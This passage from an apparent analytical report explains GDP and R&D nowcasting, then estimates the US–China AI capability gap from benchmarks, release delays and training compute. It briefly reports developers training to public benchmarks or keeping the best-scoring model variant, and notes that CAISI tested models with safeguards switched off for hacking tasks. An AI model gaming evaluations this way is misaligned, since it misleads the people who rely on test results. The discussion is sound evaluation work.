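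The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses a larger version, with 35 series, including GDP, going back to 1985 (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023, *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*). All the series depend on one global factor, and groups of them also share narrower factors for surveys, the labour market and prices. To join monthly and quarterly data, the model treats a quarter's growth as a weighted average of growth in five months, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. It also lets the noise in each series change over time, so when a series starts to produce large errors, its estimated noise grows and its later readings count for less.

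The bank updates the nowcast every Friday and shows how much each data release contributed. A release moves the nowcast only if it differs from what the model predicted, so a rise in retail sales lowers the nowcast if the model had predicted a bigger one. In the week before 20 January 2023, for example, retail sales and industrial production were both below the model's predictions and pulled the estimate down.

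### Testing on the data as they stood

Testing a nowcasting method on today's data can easily make it look better than it is. The monthly figures in a current database include revisions that were not available at the time, and a model fitted to the whole history has already used data from the quarters it is supposed to estimate. A fair test uses data vintages, which are the files as they stood on each past date. For each date in turn, the economist fits the model to that date's vintage and records the nowcast. The economist then compares the nowcasts with what BEA announced.

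Almuzara and colleagues did this for every quarter from spring 2006, refitting the model once a quarter and updating it each Friday. Their test still has one weakness, which they acknowledge by calling it a "historical reconstruction". They tested a newer model on old data. The model includes a factor for COVID-19 that switches on in March 2020 and off after September, which nobody could have specified in March 2020.

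Nowcasts published at the time don't have this problem. The Atlanta Fed has stored its estimates since 2011. The New York Fed began publishing nowcasts in 2016. It archives each one when BEA's first estimate appears so that readers can check it, as its *Just Released* (2019) explains.

The tester must also choose which official estimate to measure the nowcast against. Before the pandemic, the New York model's final nowcast had a typical error of 1.1 points against BEA's first estimate and 1.4 points against its third. BEA's November 2026 revision of 0.9 points was larger than GDPNow's average final error.

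### How accurate GDP nowcasts have been

The table gives the New York model's typical error against BEA's first estimate, in percentage points of annual growth. Each figure is the square root of the average squared error that Almuzara and colleagues report.

| Nowcast made | 2006 to 2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before the first estimate | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One month before | 1.2 | 2.5 |
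| One day before | 1.1 | 2.8 |

In the earlier period, errors shrank as data arrived. GDP growth had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between 2000 and 2019, according to Higgins, so someone who guessed the average every quarter would have been off by about that much. The final nowcast's error was roughly half as large. From mid-2014 to 2019, GDPNow's final estimate missed by 0.51 points on average, against 0.52 for a survey of professional forecasters, according to TABE's *The Atlanta Fed’s GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021), a set of webinar slides. GDPNow's errors on the components of GDP added up to about 1.5 points, but many of them cancelled out.

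In the later period the errors were more than twice as large and did not shrink. BEA's first estimates for those ten quarters averaged 3.0%, and guessing 3.0% every time would have given a typical error of 2.8 points. The New York model, which uses 35 series, had the same typical error on its last day. However, nobody knew that average in advance, and ten quarters is a small sample, in which a single miss in early 2022 accounted for about two-fifths of the total squared error.

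The collapse of 2020 shows how such models fail. For January to March, the reconstructed New York nowcast stood at +0.6% the day before BEA announced −4.8%, because most of the available data described the weeks before the lockdowns. For April to June, the nowcast went from −2.2% on 3 April to −16.4% two weeks later. When the April employment figures came out, it fell to −143.1%, which is impossible because an economy cannot shrink by more than 100%. The model was estimated on 35 years of data in which jobs and output moved together by small amounts, and it extended that relation to a drop many times larger than any in those years. By late July the estimate was back to −36.4%, close to BEA's −32.9%.

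The model's stated uncertainty was worse than its estimates. Its final nowcast for July to September 2020 was 24.9%, with a band only 2.7 points wide that was supposed to contain the true figure 68% of the time. BEA announced 33.1%. The New York Fed had to suspend its original model in September 2021 and relaunched the nowcast with the new model two years later (New York Fed, 2023).

GDPNow's average final error rose to 2.20 points between early 2020 and mid-2021, and the professional forecasters' rose to 1.58. The forecasters had news that the model had no way to take in, including reports that infections were rising, shops were closing, and Congress had passed a relief package that would put money in people's accounts. The comparison slightly favors the forecasters, since a consensus averages dozens of forecasts and most individual forecasters do worse than the average. But in the first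 and last quarters of 2020, GDPNow did poorly even compared with individual forecasters.

The problem outlasted the pandemic. *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic* (Higgins and McTier, 2022) reports that GDPNow's last estimate for early 2022 was growth of 0.4%, and BEA then announced a fall of 1.4%. Accuracy recovered in 2023 and 2024, but GDPNow made its largest error since 2020 in the first quarter of 2025. Importers were bringing in goods, including a great deal of gold, ahead of new tariffs. Gold held as an investment doesn't count towards GDP, but it does appear in the monthly trade figures, so GDPNow counted it as reducing growth. Higgins's team introduced a version that removed the gold, which was more accurate but still missed by a wide margin. Imports of medicines caused another error, because BEA used its judgement to adjust its inventory figures for them and the model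 could not.

Early estimates need the most caution. GDPNow's growth estimate for July to September 2021 started at 6.1% on 30 July and had fallen to 1.2% by mid-October. BEA's first figure was 2.0%.

### Google Flu Trends

In the gold episode, an indicator changed its meaning. Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of the same problem. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) takes one to two weeks to report the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness. In 2008 Google began estimating the current share from searches. Its engineers, Ginsberg and colleagues, explained in *Nature* in 2009 that they had tested how well each of 50 million common search terms tracked the CDC's past figures, and kept 45. On data they had held back, their estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

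The estimates then went wrong in both directions. They were too low in the first wave of swine flu, which came in spring 2009, outside the usual flu season. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were about twice the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that they were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

They gave two main explanations. The first was that Google had fitted 50 million candidate terms to 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance. The engineers had to throw out searches about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu. The second was that the search engine that produced the data kept changing. Google began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes probably increased flu searches even when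 flu itself had not increased. News coverage also led healthy people to search for flu.

A simple projection from the CDC's own two-week-old figures had an average error of 0.31, compared with 0.49 for Google's flu estimates. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. So the search data were useful, but only to someone who kept correcting them against the late official figures. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. An analyst who tracks a rival laboratory through its job adverts or its engineers' online posts could be misled in the same way, because companies change how they advertise.

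### Estimating Chinese growth from outside

China publishes official GDP figures, but economists have doubted them. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that the province's GDP figures were "man-made", according to a diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010. He said he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. Journalists and banks soon built "Li Keqiang indices" from those three measures.

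The indices worked less well as the economy changed. In 2015 China's official growth was 6.9%, but electricity use rose by only 0.5% and rail freight fell by about 12%. Some observers concluded that China was close to recession. Another explanation is that growth had moved from steel and coal, which need power and trains, to services, which need much less of either. An index with fixed weights cannot distinguish a slowdown from a shift of this kind.

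To choose better weights, economists need a measure that Chinese officials do not control. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel used other countries' records of their exports to China. They tested which domestic indicators best tracked these exports and combined eight of them into an index of the business cycle. They found that Chinese statistics had broadly become more reliable over time, but that official GDP added little information beyond the other indicators. Official GDP growth had also been suspiciously smooth since 2013, barely moving around a slowly falling trend while the other measures kept fluctuating.

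Economists agree less about the level of growth. Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song re-estimated output from value-added tax records, which local officials have less reason to inflate, and concluded in 2019 that growth after 2008 had been almost two points a year lower than reported. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin used the brightness of night-time lights in satellite images to set the weights and found that growth may have been higher than reported. The two groups disagreed even though both worked carefully with data from outside the GDP accounts. Outside indicators therefore seem fairly good for detecting when a rival's growth speeds up or slows down, but poor for measuring how fast it is growing. For AI, that would make it easier to notice a burst of investment by a Chinese laboratory than to tell how good its best model is.

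### Nowcasting research spending

Research and development (R&D) spending is more closely related to technology than GDP is, but the official figures come much later. Governments collect them through surveys every one or two years and publish them two to three years after the spending. In *Nowcasting R&D Expenditures* (2024), Aboutorabi and de Rassenfosse tried to estimate them from web searches in eight countries, including the United States and China. They started with search terms that people involved in research might use, such as "R&D jobs", "patent attorney" and "R&D tax credit". From these they drew 57 topics in Google Trends, which reports how popular a search is in each country and month. They rejected patents as an indicator because patents are filed at least a year after the spending and usually published later still.

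Their model is a neural network, a program that learns a flexible relation between inputs and outputs from examples. It has three hidden layers of 200, 20 and 20 units, and they averaged ten copies with different random starting points to get steadier results. They pooled the data from all eight countries and compared seven sets of inputs, which combined the search data, past R&D spending and six economic variables such as GDP per head and unemployment. Their benchmark was a plain linear regression on the same inputs.

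The networks generally beat the linear regressions. The network with the lowest average error used only searches from the previous three years. Adding past R&D spending made it worse, which is odd because spending changes slowly and last year's figure is normally an excellent guide to this year's. Adding searches from the current year did not help either, although up-to-date information is the main reason for using search data in a nowcast. Aboutorabi and de Rassenfosse warn that the best network's result is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has partly memorised its examples. That seems right, because eighteen years of data for eight countries give at most 144 yearly figures, and a network of this size has about 40,000 adjustable weights. The paper shows its errors as box plots without stating an average, so they are hard to compare with the errors in GDP nowcasts.

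The method is also weakest for China, where an analyst of the US–China gap would most want to use it. Few people in China can use Google, and Aboutorabi and de Rassenfosse say this makes the Chinese search data unreliable. In South Korea and Japan, Google competes with strong local search engines.

They then split each year's spending into months. To measure how much each topic mattered, they changed each input by about 1% and recorded how much the network's output changed. Each month's share of the annual total depended on how popular the important topics were that month. This step needs search data for the whole year and, normally, the official total, so it fills in past months and does not estimate the present.

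No monthly figures for R&D spending exist, so Aboutorabi and de Rassenfosse correlated growth in their monthly estimates with growth in American research services employment at different time lags. They describe the link as strong, but the results are hard to interpret. For the neural network, the correlation was −0.39 at a lag of five months in one direction and +0.29 at five months in the other, with both signs in between. A standard statistical method for splitting annual figures gave +0.46 in the same month. The two methods also disagreed about month-to-month growth in American R&D spending, with a correlation of −0.17 between their estimates. Aboutorabi and de Rassenfosse argue that either sign could make sense, since a company may hire researchers before or after it buys their equipment. But if a positive or negative correlation at any lag counts as support, almost any series would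 pass the test. They concede that they cannot tell which method is best without true monthly figures.

Company accounts are a more direct source. The OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026) describes a tracker that collects R&D spending from the annual and quarterly reports of the world's largest spenders. Its figures are actual spending and at most months old. But only some countries require companies to disclose these figures, and a private laboratory can usually keep its spending secret. The tracker also combines all of a company's research, so an analyst can see that Alphabet or Alibaba is spending more, but not how much went into training models.

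## Measuring the gap from released models

An analyst can estimate what a rival's research spending has produced by testing the models the rival releases. Readers usually want the result in months, as in "eight months behind". To get it, testers run many models on the same benchmarks and place them on one scale, called a capability index. They then plot the best American model's score at each date, which gives a rising line that represents the American frontier. The gap is the time since that line reached the score of the rival's new model.

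### One scale for all models

The simplest index would be an average of benchmark scores. It works badly because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken the same ones. Testers tend to drop a benchmark once every new model gets nearly everything right, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have hardly any benchmarks in common. Item response theory (IRT) solves a similar problem in education, where pupils may sit different exam papers. It estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions:

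*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* solves task *j*, θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, which can have gaps where a model never tried a task.

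CAISI publishes models' abilities in points, much like chess ratings. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, and an extra 200 multiplies them by about three. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, a model with 800 points has a 50% chance of solving a task of difficulty 800, a 24% chance at 1,000 and a 9% chance at 1,200.

The formula gives each model a single ability, so a stronger model has the same advantage on every task, from algebra to hacking. In practice, a model's advantage varies by task. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet when CAISI tested it in November 2025. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 in one mathematics contest, 93% to 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a set of hacking challenges, against GPT-5's 74%. A single score for such a model depends on how much weight the tester gives each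 subject. CAISI weights its subject areas equally, so a tester who cared mostly about software would get a different number.

### CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI built its scale from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and ran V4 Pro on nine of the benchmarks in April 2026. The table compares V4 Pro with two American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Every row except the last shows the percentage of tasks solved.

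| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
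| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Ability in points | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times higher (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. The difference is smaller on whole benchmarks, because they include tasks that both models can do and tasks that neither can.

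To convert points into months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 Pro resembled. That was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If the frontier rose 460 points in eight months, it rose about 57 points a month, so the margin of 28 points equals only half a month.

The gap in points and the gap in months can change independently. Without GPT-5.5, the best American model in the table would be Opus 4.6, and the lead would shrink from 460 points to 199. But V4 Pro would still be level with GPT-5, so the gap would still be eight months.

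The half-month margin accounts for chance variation in the results, but not for the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and lost to it by 14 to 17 points on the hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

### The same model on other benchmarks

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. But that report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning and estimates a gap of 3 to 6 months. It also mentions an internal test of V4 Pro as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, in which the model did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. Those two models came out in September and November 2025, so the test implies a gap of five to seven months, much nearer to CAISI's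 figure than to the two months the public benchmarks suggest.

The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches an open model with the earliest closed model that has the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. It matches V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, shows the same spread. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then three weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those gaps are about six months and four months. GLM-5.2 solved 42% of PortBench, no better than V4 Pro. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Artificial Analysis placed it alongside GPT-5.5 and that it came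 second in a web development ranking based on users' votes.

Developers have kept choosing comparisons that flatter their models. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% on DeepSWE, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both released that July. Judged by that benchmark alone, there was no longer a gap.

### From one score to several gaps

Even with the benchmarks fixed, the estimated gap in months depends on the rule for matching a model to a date. Epoch AI's capability index, whose data are public, illustrates this. It scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived.

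V4 Pro scores 149.2 on this index, with a 90% interval from 147.5 to 151.2. The table applies three reasonable rules to that score, counting back from the model's release on 24 April 2026.

| Rule | Matching date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| When did the frontier's trend line reach 149.2? | 17 July 2025 | 9.2 |
| When did the closest leading American model, GPT-5, come out? | 7 August 2025 | 8.6 |
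| When did an American model first lead by more than one point? | 7 October 2025 | 6.6 |

The last rule is the one Epoch AI used to compare Chinese and American models. It starts counting when a better model replaces GPT-5, which shortens the follower's gap by the two months when GPT-5 was still the best. The result is also sensitive to small score differences. GPT-5 Pro, which replaced GPT-5, scored 1.05 points more than V4 Pro. Had the difference been 0.99 points, the matching date would have moved to 18 November and the gap to 5.2 months.

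V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5 on both Epoch AI's index and CAISI's scale. Epoch AI places two other Chinese models from that April, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, slightly above V4 Pro, though the differences are well within the margins of error.

Using the one-point rule, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it.

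For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI found an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The 2026 analysis uses a more generous rule. It refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats an earlier frontier model in at least 5% of them. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the average from four months to six. Dividing the average lead of eight points by the frontier's yearly gain of 14 points gives about seven months. So the same scores support a gap of four, six or seven months, depending on the method and on how certain the analyst wants to be that the follower has caught up.

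### Why the published gaps differ

The table collects the main estimates, including later updates. The gaps for GLM-5.2 follow from the release dates of the models that it matched.

| Tester and date | Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Benchmarks | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | Many, combined | 7 on average |
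| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | Many, combined | 3 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine, in five subject areas | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Many, combined | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine, in four subject areas | About 6; 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
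| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Most of these numbers can be true together because they measure different things. The two averages from 2025 cover nearly the same years, but the open-weight average includes American models. Before mid-2024, the strongest open models were often from Meta's Llama series, so open models were closer to the frontier than Chinese ones. The matching rules also differ.

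CAISI measures a model when it comes out, which is when its developer looks best. Epoch AI averages the gap over every day in the period, including weeks when American developers have released new models and Chinese developers have not. The daily gap grows between Chinese releases and drops at each one.

Estimates of the gap in hacking range from 4 to 7 months because hacking involves several skills. AISI, the British testing institute, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short, narrow tasks but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks on a network. The most recent figures, from Epoch AI, are at the upper end of that range.

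CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months in May to six in July. This isn't reliable evidence that China is catching up, because the results for GLM-5.2 leave out abstract reasoning, one of the areas where V4 Pro had done badly. AISI did find a narrower gap in hacking than its earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's average gap for open models rose from three months to four, although its two analyses cover periods of very different lengths.

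### Percentages

Some comparisons give the gap as a percentage, which usually makes it look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7%, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, had 39 fewer.

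Arena's scale also uses 400 points for tenfold odds, but the odds are of winning a vote. A 39-point lead gives odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to 1, so the leader would win about 56% of direct comparisons. The lead's percentage, 2.7%, is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the lead would fall to 1.6%, but no model's chance of winning a vote would change.

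A lead of 56 votes to 44 on Arena is compatible with odds 14 times higher on CAISI's tasks. People on Arena ask mostly ordinary questions, which both models can answer well, while CAISI picks tasks hard enough to separate them. The Arena lead had also grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was only 0.4%, or about six points, behind OpenAI's o1.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Percentages like these shrink when benchmarks become too easy. For example, V4 Pro is 3% behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's OTIS-AIME mathematics test, where both score near the maximum, but 44% behind on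 PortBench. To convert a percentage gap into months, an analyst also has to know how fast the leader's score was rising.

### Training to the test

Developers can train on questions that resemble a public benchmark, or try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, public benchmarks understate the gap. Epoch AI says its four-month figure may be too low because of unreleased models and because of this practice, noting that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

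The gap between open and closed models is much larger on private benchmarks than on public ones. In 2026, the best open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. An earlier comparison, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, found that open models had not caught up with OpenAI's o1 eleven months after its preview. On Epoch AI's index, which relies largely on public benchmarks, Alibaba's Qwen3 had passed o1 in July 2025, after seven months.

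Private benchmarks have biases too, and some of them favour American models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on servers it rented, and it checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result. OpenAI has also had access to many of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. Private results are probably the better guide to what a rival's model can do now on unfamiliar work, but the true gap may be a little smaller than they show.

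### A tester with a national interest

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls on chips for China. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, came with a NIST announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that warned of risks to US national security. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), commenters in a popular thread on the forum Hacker News called the later V4 Pro evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to its private benchmarks.

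The objection has some force because outsiders can't rerun PortBench, one of the benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst. But CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it published its formula and weights. It also reported findings that were awkward for the American side, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world when it came out.

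Agreement from other evaluators is the best check on these estimates. Epoch AI, a private organisation that uses different methods and mostly different benchmarks, also puts V4 Pro level with GPT-5. AISI agrees with CAISI that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but this is weaker evidence because Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together.

### Tools, prompts and budgets

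A model's score on a software or hacking task depends on its scaffold, the program that lets it run commands, read files and try again. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and the same limit on tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The limit was one million tokens, weighted by type, for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and half that for SWE-Bench Verified. A developer could object that its model works best with its own tools or with more tokens. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for such reasons.

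Testing models under identical conditions makes the comparison fair but does not bring out each model's best performance. The scores are therefore closer to lower bounds, and the gap between them could be too large or too small. For example, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. That is a large difference near the top of a benchmark, where going from 90% to 97% correct multiplies the odds of success by 3.6. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI had only one benchmark for its overall hacking score, which widened the margin of error.

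For the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested the leading American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off so that they wouldn't refuse hacking tasks. Ordinary customers get a more restricted product, so for them the American lead in hacking is smaller than CAISI's figure. But a government comparing what the two sides could do in an emergency would want the unrestricted scores, which also suit a nowcast.

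### Distillation

American companies and the US government have accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges to distill Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

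DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation from OpenAI in 2025, when it published its R1 model in the journal *Nature*. It said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes distillation, but from specialist models that DeepSeek had trained itself, one for each area such as mathematics or coding. This technique is common, including at American laboratories. The paper's description doesn't settle whether anything else went into the specialists' training.

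Kimi K3's weak hacking results are poor evidence for the accusation, even if they fit it, as The Decoder argues. Tuning to public benchmarks would produce the same uneven results, and so would deliberately leaving attack data out of training, as Alibaba says it did with Qwen4-Max.

How a developer made a released model doesn't matter for a nowcast of what the model can do, so a distilled model's ability to find software flaws counts like any other model's. Distillation matters when the analyst uses the model to judge the developer's own research or to guess how good the developer's next model will be. A laboratory that learns from its rival's outputs can stay a few months behind at modest cost, but it would find it harder to take the lead and would lose ground if the rival blocked access.

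The gap may now be widening. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap does widen, analysts will have trouble telling how much of the change is due to lost access to American models and how much to a shortage of chips.

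## Estimating models that have not been released

All the gaps in the last section compare models that outsiders could test. To get the internal gap, which also counts models still in the laboratory, an analyst subtracts the rival's release delay from the public gap and adds the delay on their own side. Epoch AI's average public gap for Chinese models was seven months. If Chinese developers hold a model for one month and American developers for four, the internal gap is 7 − 1 + 4 = 10 months. If Chinese developers hold theirs for six months and American developers for two, it is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3 months. The assumed delays alone account for the seven-month difference between these answers, which is as large as the public gap.

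The American delay used in this calculation is the one for the older model that the rival has just matched. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, so an analyst needs to know how long OpenAI had GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025. Models OpenAI has kept back since then don't affect the calculation. If American progress has since sped up, the American lead in capability can grow a great deal while the gap in months stays the same.

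### How long developers hold models back

Only a few scattered cases show how long release delays are. Buck's essay *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, dates two OpenAI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* tracks Claude Mythos Preview after its announcement, and TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026) gives a planned launch date for a Chinese model.

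| Model | Earlier date | Later date | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 7 |
| o1 | Project known to exist, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, January to April 2024 | Release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 2026 | Still not on general release in late June 2026 | More than 4 |
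| DeepSeek V4 | Public preview, April 2026 | Official version, planned for mid-July 2026 | About 3 |

The starting dates mark different stages of development. GPT-4 was not a finished product in August 2022, because developers train a model further after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The ten months for o1 may start from an early experiment that nobody could have released.

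Buck thinks these long waits are mostly over, because competition now pushes companies to release a model soon after they finish testing it. He guesses that working inside a leading laboratory gives someone about 2.5 months of foresight. That estimate covers all foresight useful for AI safety, so it only roughly approximates the release delay. He also expects the trend to reverse if one company pulls ahead by using its own models for research, since it would then face less pressure to release them. Governments can also lengthen the wait. According to AI Futures Notes, the US government used export controls to hold back Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6.

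Evidence about Chinese developers is thinner. None of the dates for DeepSeek's V4 come from inside the company, but a mid-March headline in DoNews' *DeepSeekV4*, a page of Chinese technology news, gave April as the release month. DeepSeek was therefore probably close to finishing the model at least a month before anyone outside could test it. Chinese companies must register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, and had registered 302 by January 2025. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, judges in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that these rules lengthen development only for products meant for the public. A delay of one to three months before release seems reasonable for Chinese laboratories that compete for users, but nobody has measured it.

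Regulators can't always fill in the missing date. Kwon and Casper (2026) compared AI laws enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that some cover only models offered to outsiders, while others exempt research so broadly that a company could argue its internal use of a model falls outside the law.

### From chips to training compute

When a rival has released nothing recent, an analyst can still ask how large a model it could have trained. The usual measure is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run:

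training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of chips in the run × length of the run in seconds

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to test this. It used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days. An H800 can in principle perform about 990 trillion operations a second, but training runs usually achieve about a third of that, or 3.3 × 10¹⁴. Multiplying 2,048 by 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and by the 4.9 million seconds in 57 days gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A second method gives the same total. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text with 37 billion parameters in use at a time.

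For a secretive laboratory, an analyst has to guess every factor, starting with the chips. A country's stock is the chips its companies made, bought legally or smuggled in, minus those that have worn out. Smuggled chips are especially hard to count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

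The table works through an invented laboratory. It counts chips as equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations per second per chip | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Share of chips in the run | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 90 days | 135 days |
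| Training compute | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

Each factor's high value is at most four times its low value, but multiplying the four factors makes the high result 70 times the low one. The four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each low-to-high range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the 90% range for the product extends about a factor of three above and below the middle value, from 9 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵.

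That is still a ninefold range. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, ninefold is about 16 months of growth, more than twice the public gap between China and the United States. The independence assumption also makes the result look better than it is, because a laboratory short of chips might well run them for longer or put a larger share into one model.

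### How many chips Huawei could make

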